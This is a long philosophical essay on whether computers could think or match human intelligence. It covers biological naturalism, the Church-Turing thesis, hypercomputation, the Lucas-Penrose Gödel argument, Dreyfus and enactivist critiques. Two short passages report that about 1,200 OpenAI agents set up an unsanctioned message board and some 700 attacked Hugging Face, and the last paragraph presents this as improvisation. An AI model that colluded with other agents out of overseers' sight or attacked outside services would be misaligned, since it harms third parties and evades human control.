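Searle disliked the label "materialist", but thought brains produce minds by ordinary biological processes. Kary and Mahner accept the label and argue that functionalists don't take materialism seriously enough. As emergentist materialists, they hold that a new property such as thinking depends on what a system's parts are and how they fit together. They object to Putnam's remark that "We could be made out of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter".

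Kary and Mahner's argument depends on a distinction between activities and tasks. A thing's activities are its own changes of state, and its tasks are the effects people design it to have on other things. An engine's activity is burning fuel, and its task is driving the wheels. Very different things can do the same task, but an activity belongs to the things that undergo it. They hold that thinking is an activity of brains and that computation is a task people give to machines.

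They use digestion to explain why simulation is not enough. If digesting means breaking substances down chemically and storing the energy in other molecules, then some chemical factories digest, but a computer running a perfect model of the stomach does not, because none of the required reactions take place in it. If modelling something were the same as being it, they write, "Kepler would be a solar system and Galilei a cannonball". In the same way, they say, a computer model of a thinking thing doesn't think.

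It is hard to know whether thinking is like digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything, or like calculation, where the simulation gives a real answer. Kary and Mahner reply that problems and solutions are abstract, whereas thinking is a concrete process. They also point out that every thinking thing we know of has a brain, and that anyone who applies the word "thinking" to anything else has to show which feature of brains is essential. That demand is reasonable, but failing to meet it would leave open whether silicon can think.

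Kary and Mahner are most persuasive about engineering. Often very few materials can perform a demanding function. Inventors struggled to find a filament for the light bulb, and Kary and Mahner say that only glass has all the properties that practical high-quality lenses need. They expect finding a substitute for nerve tissue to be far harder. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has also argued that the mind may, in practice, depend on what it is made of.

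Seth uses the term "biological naturalism", which he takes from Searle, for the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. In his account, the brain continually predicts the signals it receives, including signals from inside the body, such as those about blood pressure. Predictions about the body help to keep it alive, and Seth thinks they underlie emotions and the basic feeling of being a self. Even single cells constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, which computers don't do.

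Seth also makes an argument about the energy that computation uses. Ordinary software can outlast any machine that runs it, but only because the hardware constantly uses energy to correct errors. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has called the alternative "mortal computation", in which the calculation cannot be separated from the hardware that runs it. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could move a brain's computations to a chip unchanged, though a chip might still get the same results by a method that uses more energy.

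Seth says that his arguments give reasons to doubt that machines could be conscious but do not prove it impossible. That seems right, because he makes a good case that human consciousness is closely tied to staying alive, but consciousness in other things might not be. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the related point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. Enactivists make a broader claim, that the mind consists in a living body's interactions with its surroundings.

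Block raises a more limited objection in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), distinguishing the computational roles in a brain from the biological mechanisms that fill them. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post about the paper, *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block suggests that those mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness. One could reply that the mechanisms are also computations at a smaller scale, but Block thinks that at some still smaller scale we reach something that isn't computation.

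Block told the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview, "I'm a physicalist". He also said that machines may one day have access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and action, without having any experience, and that some simple animals may have experience without access consciousness. Carroll, whose views were close to computational functionalism before the interview, said that he might be changing his mind, while remaining a physicalist.

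### What would do the thinking?

Olson raises a problem even for people who accept that computers can have thoughts. He argues that if there is a thought, something must be thinking it, and defenders of thinking machines rarely say what that would be.

The obvious candidate for the thinker is the computer, an object made of metal, plastic and silicon. Olson considers this the best answer, but it has odd results. If someone ran an intelligent program on a desktop computer for an hour, the computer would be intelligent for that hour and then mindless again. Erasing the program would not destroy the thinker. Copying all the data to another computer would not move it either, though many people would prefer to say that the thinker had moved. The second computer would just come to believe, falsely, that it had done everything the first one did.

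The thinker might instead be a separate object that shares all its matter with the computer, as some philosophers say a statue is distinct from its lump of clay. The thinker could then begin and end with the program. But suppose a computer came into existence with the program already running and was destroyed before the program stopped. The computer and the thinker would then be physically identical, with the same history and surroundings, yet only one would have a mind. Few materialists could accept that, since it conflicts with the idea that there is no mental difference without a physical one.

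Language models have complicated the question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chalmers has listed several things that a person talking to a chatbot might be talking to, including the model itself, the hardware running it, and a "thread" that exists only for one conversation. The answer would matter a great deal for counting how many beings could suffer, but it doesn't affect how well the chatbot performs a task such as writing a contract.

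### Which objections bear on performance?

Most of these objections concern experience, or whether a machine's process deserves to be called thinking. Such an objection need not imply much about performance. Kary and Mahner imagine a computer that models their own behaviour so well that it could replace them at any cocktail party or write the rest of their article, yet they deny that it would think. They accept that thoughtless devices can do some of the tasks for which we use intelligence, and suggest the name "Substitute or Simulated Intelligence". A machine that could do all such tasks would be AGI by a performance definition, whatever they called it.

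Godfrey-Smith makes the same distinction about recent AI systems. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), the interviewer asked him about an incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He said that such systems can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life". He thinks consciousness needs a nervous system, in which cells signal to one another and large-scale electrical rhythms pass through the whole. There is evidence that these rhythms help control attention in people and even in fruit flies. That would make them important to how brains perform, but it doesn't mean that every machine needs them to select what is relevant.

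*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital systems by what they concern. Seven are about physical structure, such as electromagnetic fields or living tissue, four are about how a system organises its processing, and only three are about the relation between inputs and outputs. One of these three is that consciousness requires an ability that no computer could have. If that were true, and people used that ability in cognitive work, lacking it would also limit computers' performance.

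In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a form of biological naturalism that could have the same consequence. On this view, computers lack something, perhaps a metabolism, that a system needs to reach a certain level of sophistication in what it can do. Seth also considers the possibility that some forms of intelligence are distinctively biological and that no simulation will ever be good enough to reproduce them. But he says an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly about doing. He does not accept this for consciousness.

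A sceptic could argue that some tasks require consciousness. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, though he thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow either to exist without the other. Chandaria and colleagues find close overlap between the features that matter in theories of consciousness and those that general intelligence needs. The overlap helps the sceptic less than it might seem to, because many of these features concern how a system handles information, and a machine could have them whether or not it felt anything.

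The objections that bear on performance mostly concern copying the brain. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that no chip could replace a neuron should give little weight to a forecast that relies on silicon brains built cell by cell. She can still put the chance of AGI above 10 per cent, because a machine might do the same work by other means. But she cannot use functionalism to show that one will. Functionalists claim that anything with the right organisation has a mind, but engineers would still have to find an organisation that works and a material that can support it.

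## Can a computer reproduce everything a brain does?

Step 2 of the argument is that a computer could reproduce the brain's processes closely enough. Its defenders often cite the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns the calculations that a person can do by following instructions with pencil and paper. They treat it as if Turing had proved the much broader claim that a computer can imitate anything that obeys laws.

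### What a person following rules can compute

In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed an exact definition of calculation by a fixed method, such as long division. At that time a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the conditions such a method must meet. It must consist of finitely many exact instructions, give its result in a finite number of steps, and require no equipment beyond pencil and paper and no insight or ingenuity.

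Turing's definition uses the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square and, following a finite table of rules, may write or erase a symbol there, move one square left or right, and change its internal state. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a fixed method. Logicians accept the thesis, partly because very different definitions of such methods all led to the same set of functions.

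There are also problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on any given input. Suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

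If a brain could solve the halting problem, it would do something that no ordinary computer can do. The Church-Turing thesis does not rule this out, because it covers only what people can calculate by following instructions without insight. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the philosopher Jack Copeland calls it the "Church-Turing fallacy" to think that the thesis, or anything Turing proved, guarantees that a computer can simulate the brain. He finds this mistake in both Searle and the Churchlands, who disagreed about the Chinese room. Newell made a related mistake by treating the agreement among definitions of human calculation as evidence about every possible machine. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) concludes that the thesis does not support the view that the mind computes, which he regards as an empirical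 hypothesis.

Copeland's counterexample comes from Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis. Turing described an "O-machine", a Turing machine with an extra component, an "oracle", that answers questions no Turing machine can answer. One oracle might solve the halting problem, for instance. Turing did not explain how an oracle would work, because he was classifying mathematical problems. Copeland points out that a brain might be an O-machine if the laws of nature allowed some physical process to do the oracle's job. Such a brain would contain nothing immaterial. A materialist can therefore reject step 2 without contradiction, and so can a functionalist, because the description of an O-machine doesn't specify what it is made of. Copeland gives no evidence that brains are O-machines. He argues only that this is a scientific question that can't be settled by logic.

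### From people to physical systems

Step 2 depends on a claim about physics. In 1985 David Deutsch, the British physicist who laid the foundations of quantum computing, proposed that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He recognised that an ordinary Turing machine, which moves in distinct steps, could not perfectly simulate a world of continuous quantities, so he described a universal quantum computer for this purpose. Later versions of the claim usually require only that a computer can simulate the system to any chosen accuracy. If a computer can simulate a brain in this way, step 2 follows. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object that the simulation would need a mathematical model of the brain, which they argue nobody can supply.

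Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011) distinguishes modest versions of this idea from bold ones and defends a modest one. The modest thesis is that no physical device that computes can compute more than a Turing machine can. The bold thesis covers every physical system, including those that do not compute, such as planets moving round the Sun. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* adds a "super-bold" thesis that a computer could also answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future.

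Step 2 requires the bold thesis, but only for brains. The modest thesis would help only if someone had already shown that brains compute. The super-bold thesis is stronger than step 2 requires. A computer might calculate where each planet will be at any moment even though no program could determine whether the planets will ever fly apart. Similarly, a machine could do everything a person does even if no one could answer every question about what it will eventually do.

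Robin Gandy came closest to proving a physical thesis. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) explains his 1980 analysis. His two assumptions about physics were that a machine's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light, so only a limited number of neighbouring parts can affect any given part during one step. He also assumed that the machine has a limited number of types of basic part and that the structure of its states has limited complexity. From these assumptions he proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a machine can.

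The Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, is a simple case. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of the eight cells around it. Even if the grid is enormous and all its cells change at once, a computer can go through them one at a time, looking up each cell's next state in a short table.

A brain meets both of Gandy's physical assumptions, since its parts have a minimum size and its signals travel far more slowly than light. But his proof applies only to deterministic machines that work in distinct steps. He excluded "essentially analogue" machines, which work with continuous quantities, so the proof doesn't cover the nervous system as Turing described it.

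Copeland and colleagues think Gandy's proof has a gap even for the machines he meant to cover. They describe two ordinary computers in a strongly curved region of space-time, perhaps near a huge rotating black hole. The first computer can run forever while only an hour passes for the second. The second computer records an initial answer that a certain program never stops, then has the first run the program and send a signal if it stops. If a signal arrives, the second computer changes its answer. At the end of the hour its answer is correct, so the pair has solved the halting problem.

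Copeland calls this kind of calculation, which no Turing machine can do, "hypercomputation". Critics object that gravity would boost the signal's energy so much that it might destroy the receiver, and that a computer running for ever would need unlimited memory. Defenders have proposed solutions to both problems. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether the modest, bold or super-bold thesis is true. But brains contain no black holes, so even if someone could build this machine, and thereby refute the bold thesis as a claim about everything, a computer might still be able to simulate a brain.

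### A wave that no computer can follow

The known laws of physics mostly describe behaviour that a computer can approximate. Mathematicians make the idea of approximation exact by defining a real number as computable if some program can, for any whole number *m*, find a fraction within 1/2ᵐ of it. Pi is computable in this sense.

A function on real numbers is computable if it meets two conditions. It must turn computable sequences of numbers into computable sequences, and a program must be able to work out how accurately we need to know the input to get the output to within any chosen error. Addition meets both conditions. To find *x* + *y* to within 1/2ᵏ, it is enough to know *x* and *y* each to within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.

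This definition answers an objection that Piccinini raised against some bold theses. If physical quantities are continuous, most of their exact values are numbers that no program can produce and nobody could write on a Turing machine's tape. Copeland and Shagrir accept this but require only that a computer get as close as we like to the right answer. It can do this for addition even when the numbers being added are not computable.

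In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the three-dimensional wave equation, a law that describes sound among other things, breaks the first condition. They constructed a starting wave that a computer can approximate as closely as we like, but that develops into a wave for which no computer can do this. This is possible because the later wave depends on the slope of the starting wave as well as its height. Ripples can be too low to change the height much but still steep enough to change the slope, so they could put an uncomputable pattern in the slopes while keeping the heights computable.

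This probably could not happen in nature. Copeland and Shagrir report that the philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky thought such a complicated starting wave would hardly arise naturally, and that he added that physicists never measure anything to more than a few decimal places. In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved that a computer can calculate the later wave if it also receives good enough approximations to the starting slopes, and they doubted that anyone could use the example to build a machine more powerful than Turing's. Copeland and Shagrir still draw the limited conclusion that a physical law need not turn computable conditions into computable results.

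This means we cannot infer that a system is computable just from knowing that exact equations govern it. But the construction gives little reason to doubt step 2, because it needs ripples that get finer without limit, and a real sound wave cannot have ripples finer than the gaps between molecules. In a warm, wet brain, the random motion of molecules would drown out such fine detail.

### Chaos, analogue quantities and chance

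In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they become large. Copeland and Shagrir take an example from Pitowsky, in which a particle bounces between mirrors and any error in our estimate of its position doubles every round. To know its position to within 1/2 after *k* rounds, we have to know its starting position to within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is about one part in 2,000 for ten rounds and about one part in two million billion for fifty. If brains are even partly like this, no measurement will be precise enough for a computer to predict what a particular person will be thinking next month.

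Chaotic systems are hard to predict because we don't know their exact starting conditions. Many follow simple equations, and a computer given the exact starting conditions can calculate a later state to any accuracy. Turing also saw that the computer need only behave as some person might. A climate model cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds on 3 March 2050, but it can simulate typical March weather there. Similarly, a second cup of coffee one morning in 1898 might have made Marie Curie's thoughts that afternoon quite different, but she would still have been an excellent physicist. A simulated brain that drifted from the original in this way would be just as useful for AGI, though the drift would matter more to someone who wanted the machine to continue her own life.

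This reply assumes that intelligence does not depend on details too small to survive the brain's own noise. That assumption seems safe, because people still think well when their temperature, blood sugar and surroundings vary, and these changes disturb the brain far more than a small measurement error would.

The continuous quantities in a brain are probably no obstacle to a digital computer, because real neurons are noisy and a computer can calculate with more digits than the noise leaves intact. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that an idealised neural network could compute things no Turing machine can if its connection strengths were numbers with infinitely many exact digits, which would in effect contain the answers. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen later showed that even a small amount of noise removes this power. Campero and colleagues describe the objection that consciousness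 needs analogue processing, which a digital machine could only imitate. Even if that is right, the imitation could perform as well as the original.

Randomness threatens the bold thesis more directly. Church proved in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite sequence that is truly random. Copeland and Shagrir say that the bold thesis is false if a physical system can produce random digits without limit. But an engineer who thought that intelligence needed real randomness could connect the computer to a random physical source, such as a radioactive sample. The computer would only need to make its choices with suitable probabilities, as in Turing's example of pi.

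In any case, no human being produces an infinite sequence. Suppose that during a lifetime a person can distinguish only finitely many inputs and give only finitely many responses. A finite table could then list a suitable response to every possible history of inputs, and a computer could look up the answers. The table would be far larger than the one for chess, and nobody could build it. But if such a table is possible in principle, the dispute is about whether a program small and fast enough to be practical could give the same responses. The bold thesis does not settle this, because it sets no limit on time or memory. Pitowsky doubted that Turing machines could simulate all physical processes efficiently. If brains turned out to use quantum effects that ordinary computers can simulate only very slowly, engineers might need a quantum computer.

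### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the most famous argument against step 2 in 1961, and Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994. They used a 1931 theorem by the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic. G(F) means, in effect, that F cannot prove G(F).

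If F did prove this sentence, the sentence would be false. F could also confirm that the proof existed, and so it would prove the opposite as well. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), and since that is exactly what G(F) claims, the sentence is true. The argument against machine minds then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the arithmetical truths a mathematician can establish are exactly those that some formal system F can prove. This would be so if a computer program could reproduce her reasoning.
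2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. She constructs the sentence G(F) by Gödel's method.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
5. She can nevertheless see that G(F) is true.
6. She can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption.

Because the same reasoning applies to any F, Lucas concluded that no machine could be a complete model of the mind.

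Putnam had given the main reply in 1960, in response to an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician has shown only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than F, she would have to prove that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F describes all her mathematical reasoning, she can no more prove F consistent than F can.

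A mathematician may be sure that she is consistent, but mathematicians have been wrong about this before. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that his axioms led to a contradiction. Turing made a similar point about machines in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, so it sets no such limit on a person or a machine that sometimes makes mistakes and corrects them.

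The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the mathematician might be a machine without being able to find out which one. She would then not know what F was, so she could not construct the right sentence. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He hoped for the first but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

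Penrose replied that he was concerned with what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt once they have corrected their mistakes, and in 1994 he gave a new version of the argument. Suppose that I am the formal system F, and let F′ be F together with the assumption that I am F. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F′ must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. I reached this conclusion by assuming that I am F, so F′ can reach it too. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence if it is sound. Penrose concludes that I am not F.

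In *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, a review of the 1994 book, Chalmers (1995) argued that the contradiction comes from the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. He argued that this claim leads to a contradiction even if we don't assume that the thinker is a machine. The online essay *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* also disputes this version. It accepts that a formal system could describe a brain by following its physics, but denies that the thinker knows the new Gödel sentence to be true.

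I think this reply succeeds, although it only blocks a proof.

 Human mathematicians might still be able to do something that no program can, but Gödel's theorem does not show that they do.

### Mathematics by machine

Recent AI systems have proved new theorems, but this bears on the argument less directly than one might expect. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle together solved problem 728 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so people can confirm that the proof is valid without trusting the companies.

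Other results from the same period were less certain. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research in a project called First Proof. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably right, but withdrew one after outside mathematicians examined it. It claimed only that the other five had a high chance of being correct. Such proofs remain unverified until specialists or a program such as Lean have checked them.

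Lucas and Penrose claimed that human insight goes beyond any one formal system. A long list of theorems verified in Lean would not refute them, because every theorem Lean accepts can be proved in a fixed formal system, and neither of them denied that computers can prove such theorems. A direct test would require a truth that people can establish and a given program provably cannot. Nobody has produced one for a program that plausibly models a mathematician.

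The results do make the argument less relevant to forecasts. If original mathematics needed a non-computable kind of insight, we would expect computers to fail at it, but one succeeded in the Erdős case. Working mathematicians also never have to prove the Gödel sentences of their own minds, so a machine that could not prove its own might still do all the mathematics anyone wants done.

### Penrose's physics

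Penrose expects the non-computable element to lie in a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the relevant events take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells.

Copeland points out a difficulty with this search, which is that Penrose's argument works almost unchanged against O-machines, as Penrose acknowledges. If it shows that mathematicians are not Turing machines, it also shows that they are not Turing machines with an oracle for the halting problem, or with a stronger oracle, and so on. The physics he needs then seems to have to go beyond all of these machines. Penrose suggests that it might instead differ from every such machine without being more powerful than all of them, but he does not explain what that would involve.

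If Penrose is right about the physics, an ordinary computer could not reproduce everything a brain does, but a machine of another kind might. Copeland suggests that engineers could one day use non-computable processes, if there are any, as components. Penrose's theory would therefore rule out building AGI on an ordinary computer but not with components of this kind, though physicists would first have to identify a suitable process. Nobody has yet found a physical process, in a microtubule or anywhere else, known to do what no Turing machine can.

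## Does intelligence need a living body?

Some critics of machine intelligence reject both the soul and the computer model of the mind. They agree that physical processes carry out human thinking (step 1 of the argument) but deny that any program could fully reproduce those processes (step 2). They hold that a thinking thing needs a living body. Materialism alone does not settle the matter, since a data centre is physical but has no bodily needs such as hunger. In *Can minds be disembodied?* (2026), a talk announcement from the University of Minnesota, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong notes that materialists typically insist on a physical basis for the mind, and asks whether that basis has to be a body.

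### Dreyfus's four assumptions

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that AI research depended on four assumptions that nobody had justified.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, by processing discrete signals. Dreyfus thought the brain was at least partly analogue. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who observed that few researchers still held this assumption by the early 1970s.

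The psychological assumption is that the mind follows a program, however the brain's cells work. Dreyfus thought researchers had confused two senses of "information". People process information in the ordinary sense, because they take in meaningful things and draw conclusions from them, but the engineer Claude Shannon's technical measure has nothing to do with meaning. Dreyfus also pointed out that planets don't solve equations as they move, even though a computer can calculate their orbits that way. Newell and Simon had claimed that one of their programs completely explained how a person solved a problem, "with five exceptions". Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

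The epistemological assumption, which matters most for forecasts of performance, is that rules could reproduce what people do, even if people do not think by following rules. Dreyfus replied that people cannot put much of their knowledge into rules, and that applying a rule takes judgement, which would need further rules, and so on. But he allowed that a computer could in principle calculate the brain's physical and chemical processes, and objected only that this would not help psychology. This is a large concession, because a program that calculated these processes accurately would also reproduce the person's behaviour.

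*Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* summarises the ontological assumption as the belief that our data about the human world come in "discrete, determinate, and explicit pieces". Dreyfus answered that we usually grasp a whole situation first, and that this determines what the details are. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if we think the apple is wax, and like moisture if we think it is fresh. Someone who expects water but sips milk at first tastes neither.

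Dreyfus thought that Descartes's argument about a machine's limited parts had lost much of its force, because a modern computer has an enormous number of possible states. He suggested that people might differ from machines by having an "involved, self-moving, material body" rather than a soul. He meant both the body we experience as our power to move and handle things and the nerves and muscles that an anatomist studies. He therefore denied that a programmed computer on wheels, with mechanical arms, would be enough.

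Machines of the time could recognise between 20 and 100 sound patterns, and Dreyfus thought further progress towards a machine that typed out ordinary speech was unlikely. He argued that listeners hear the same sound waves differently depending on the meaning they expect. Ordinary phones now transcribe speech. Dreyfus was right that context matters, but computers learned to use it from large numbers of examples, without having bodies.

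Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* contains a reply by Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT. Papert thought that working out whether a mechanical arm could move fast and precisely enough to catch a ball was a routine technical problem, and that the philosophers of bodily experience whom Dreyfus cited were irrelevant to it. That seems right for any single task, but a generally intelligent robot would also have to notice that the ball was worth catching.

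### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about moving a cup also has to be given the information that this doesn't change the colour of the walls or countless other things, and nobody can list them all. Philosophers now often use the name for the broader problem of how a machine can determine what is relevant without first examining everything.

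Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, imagine a robot that has to open a coconut. Throwing the coconut at a wall doesn't work, and the only tool is an engine block that the robot uses as a paperweight. A person might see that the block's corner would crack the shell. The robot could discover by moving about at random that the block is hard and sharp, but it could equally discover that the block slides to the left, and it has no way to know which discovery matters. It also can't tell whether it is getting closer, because a partial solution doesn't partly open the coconut. Roli and colleagues conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck unless its program already contained what it needed to work out the answer.

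### What a living thing adds

People might avoid this problem because they are alive. Enactivists hold that cognition is the activity of an organism that keeps itself alive in its surroundings. They draw on autopoiesis, or self-making, an idea the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger describes how a cell makes itself. It produces proteins and other large molecules, maintains the internal conditions in which they fold and fit together, and controls what passes through its membrane so that those conditions last. A candle flame also keeps its form while matter flows through it, but it does not make its own parts.

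On this view, things become relevant because they help or threaten the organism. A bacterium swims towards food, although nobody gave it that goal. What is relevant also depends on the organism's body. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) compares a porpoise, which needs a streamlined shape to swim, with a paramecium, a single-celled organism so small that water is like syrup to it and it has to drill its way through. Programs, by contrast, get their goals from people. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing is good or bad for a program, so it can't recognise what is relevant.

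This inference is weak. Stockfish has no stake in winning at chess, yet it finds the relevant moves better than players who care a great deal. Relevance depends on having a goal, but the goal can come from someone else. An enactivist can reply that chess is what Jaeger and colleagues call a "small world", in which every problem has an exact definition. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and the problem itself is often unclear. Jaeger and colleagues call the ability to pick out what matters in such a world "relevance realization", and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it.

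### Why nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular agent. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

A screwdriver is for turning screws, but Roli and colleagues point out that it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They don't claim that it has infinitely many uses, only that nobody can state them all in advance. Nor can we deduce one use from another. An engine block's weight makes it a good paperweight, but this tells us nothing about using its corner on a coconut or keeping wine bottles in its cylinders. Their argument then goes as follows:

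1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list those uses in advance.
3. An algorithm can find only what its predefined categories already allow.
4. No algorithm can therefore be a general intelligence.

They compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make things the bricks' designers never allowed for.

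The second premise is plausible, but it doesn't support the third. A digital camera has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed range of colours, yet it can photograph an object nobody had imagined when the camera was made. Roli and colleagues would call this just a new combination of existing elements. By that standard, human ideas may be combinations too, since they depend on patterns of activity in a limited number of nerve cells. Roli and colleagues also accept that a program could discover the coconut trick if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A system that had learned millions of facts like these could find many uses nobody had listed.

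Jaeger and colleagues also argue that algorithms face a regress. A program that solves a problem by searching needs a set of possibilities to search. Choosing that set is a further problem with its own possibilities, and so on without end. They conclude that organisms, which do manage to act, must be doing something other than running an algorithm. But the regress arises only if every choice requires an earlier search. Evolution and experience have given people habits of attention, so they notice a loud noise without searching for it. Training can give a network similar habits.

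Roli and colleagues also conclude that no computer could perform all the behaviour of organisms. The difficulty of listing possibilities in advance does not establish this, since a climate model can simulate weather that nobody could have listed. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate relevance realization, but claim that they can never capture all of it. They do not show that the missing part would matter for any particular job.

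### Uploading a mind

In Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), Jaeger applies his view to mind uploading, the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer. He thinks its supporters describe the mind as a pattern of computation, leaving out the chemical, electrical and mechanical activity from which they abstracted the pattern, and then mistake the pattern for the mind itself. He finds it ironic that a theory with mechanistic origins separates mind from matter, as dualism does. Horchak's *The danger of disembodied humanity* (2026) likewise traces the longing for thought without a body from Plato and Descartes to the cognitive science of the 1950s.

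The charge of dualism is not quite fair. A song can exist on vinyl or in a computer file without being immaterial, because it always needs some physical medium. Jaeger's argument against replacing neurons one at a time is stronger. He compares this with the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted. The ship went on sailing because each plank had a definite shape and a clean boundary with the next. Neurons are harder to separate from their surroundings, as Cao's example of nitric oxide suggests. Still, a forecast of AGI doesn't have to assume that uploading will work.

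### Learned systems, robots and agents

Dreyfus aimed most of his criticism at programs built from hand-written facts and rules, whereas language models learn from examples. His point that people can't put much of their knowledge into rules helps explain why the older programs failed, but does little to show that learned systems will fail too. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network learning for itself would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies. Language models partly avoid this requirement because they learn from text written by people who have all three, so they can pick up what people find relevant without having needs of their own.

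Roli and colleagues argue that learned systems are no exception, because designers still choose the data and the measure of success. They also say that a program's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"* replies that a language model has plenty of such history in the numbers it learned during training and the text it is working on. The reply succeeds if "history" means memory, but enactivists mean an organism's continual rebuilding of itself, which a language model does not do. They would still have to explain why diagnosing an illness or drafting a contract requires such rebuilding.

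A robot has a body, but it does not make or maintain itself, so these critics do not think its body is enough. Yet *Emergence of Organisms*, which belongs to this line of work, gives an example suggesting that a robot can benefit from an affordance that nobody planned. In the example, a floor-sweeping robot accidentally gets a dent that happens to fit bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, so it reaches the sockets sooner. If it then learned to steer for the bumps, it would be exploiting a new use of its own body, whether or not it cared about being charged. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a 2022 review, takes the opposite view to Roli and colleagues. It proposes a design for a robot that would discover new uses from its experience of handling objects, on the assumption that such insights must be computable from memory. The proposal is not yet evidence that the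 design works.

Software agents that use tools have no bodies in the enactivist sense, but they can find opportunities that nobody intended. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated on what Nautilus calls an unsanctioned message board. Jaeger could answer that the agents' goals still came from outside because people had set them to work, which may be true, but the agents were still able to improvise.

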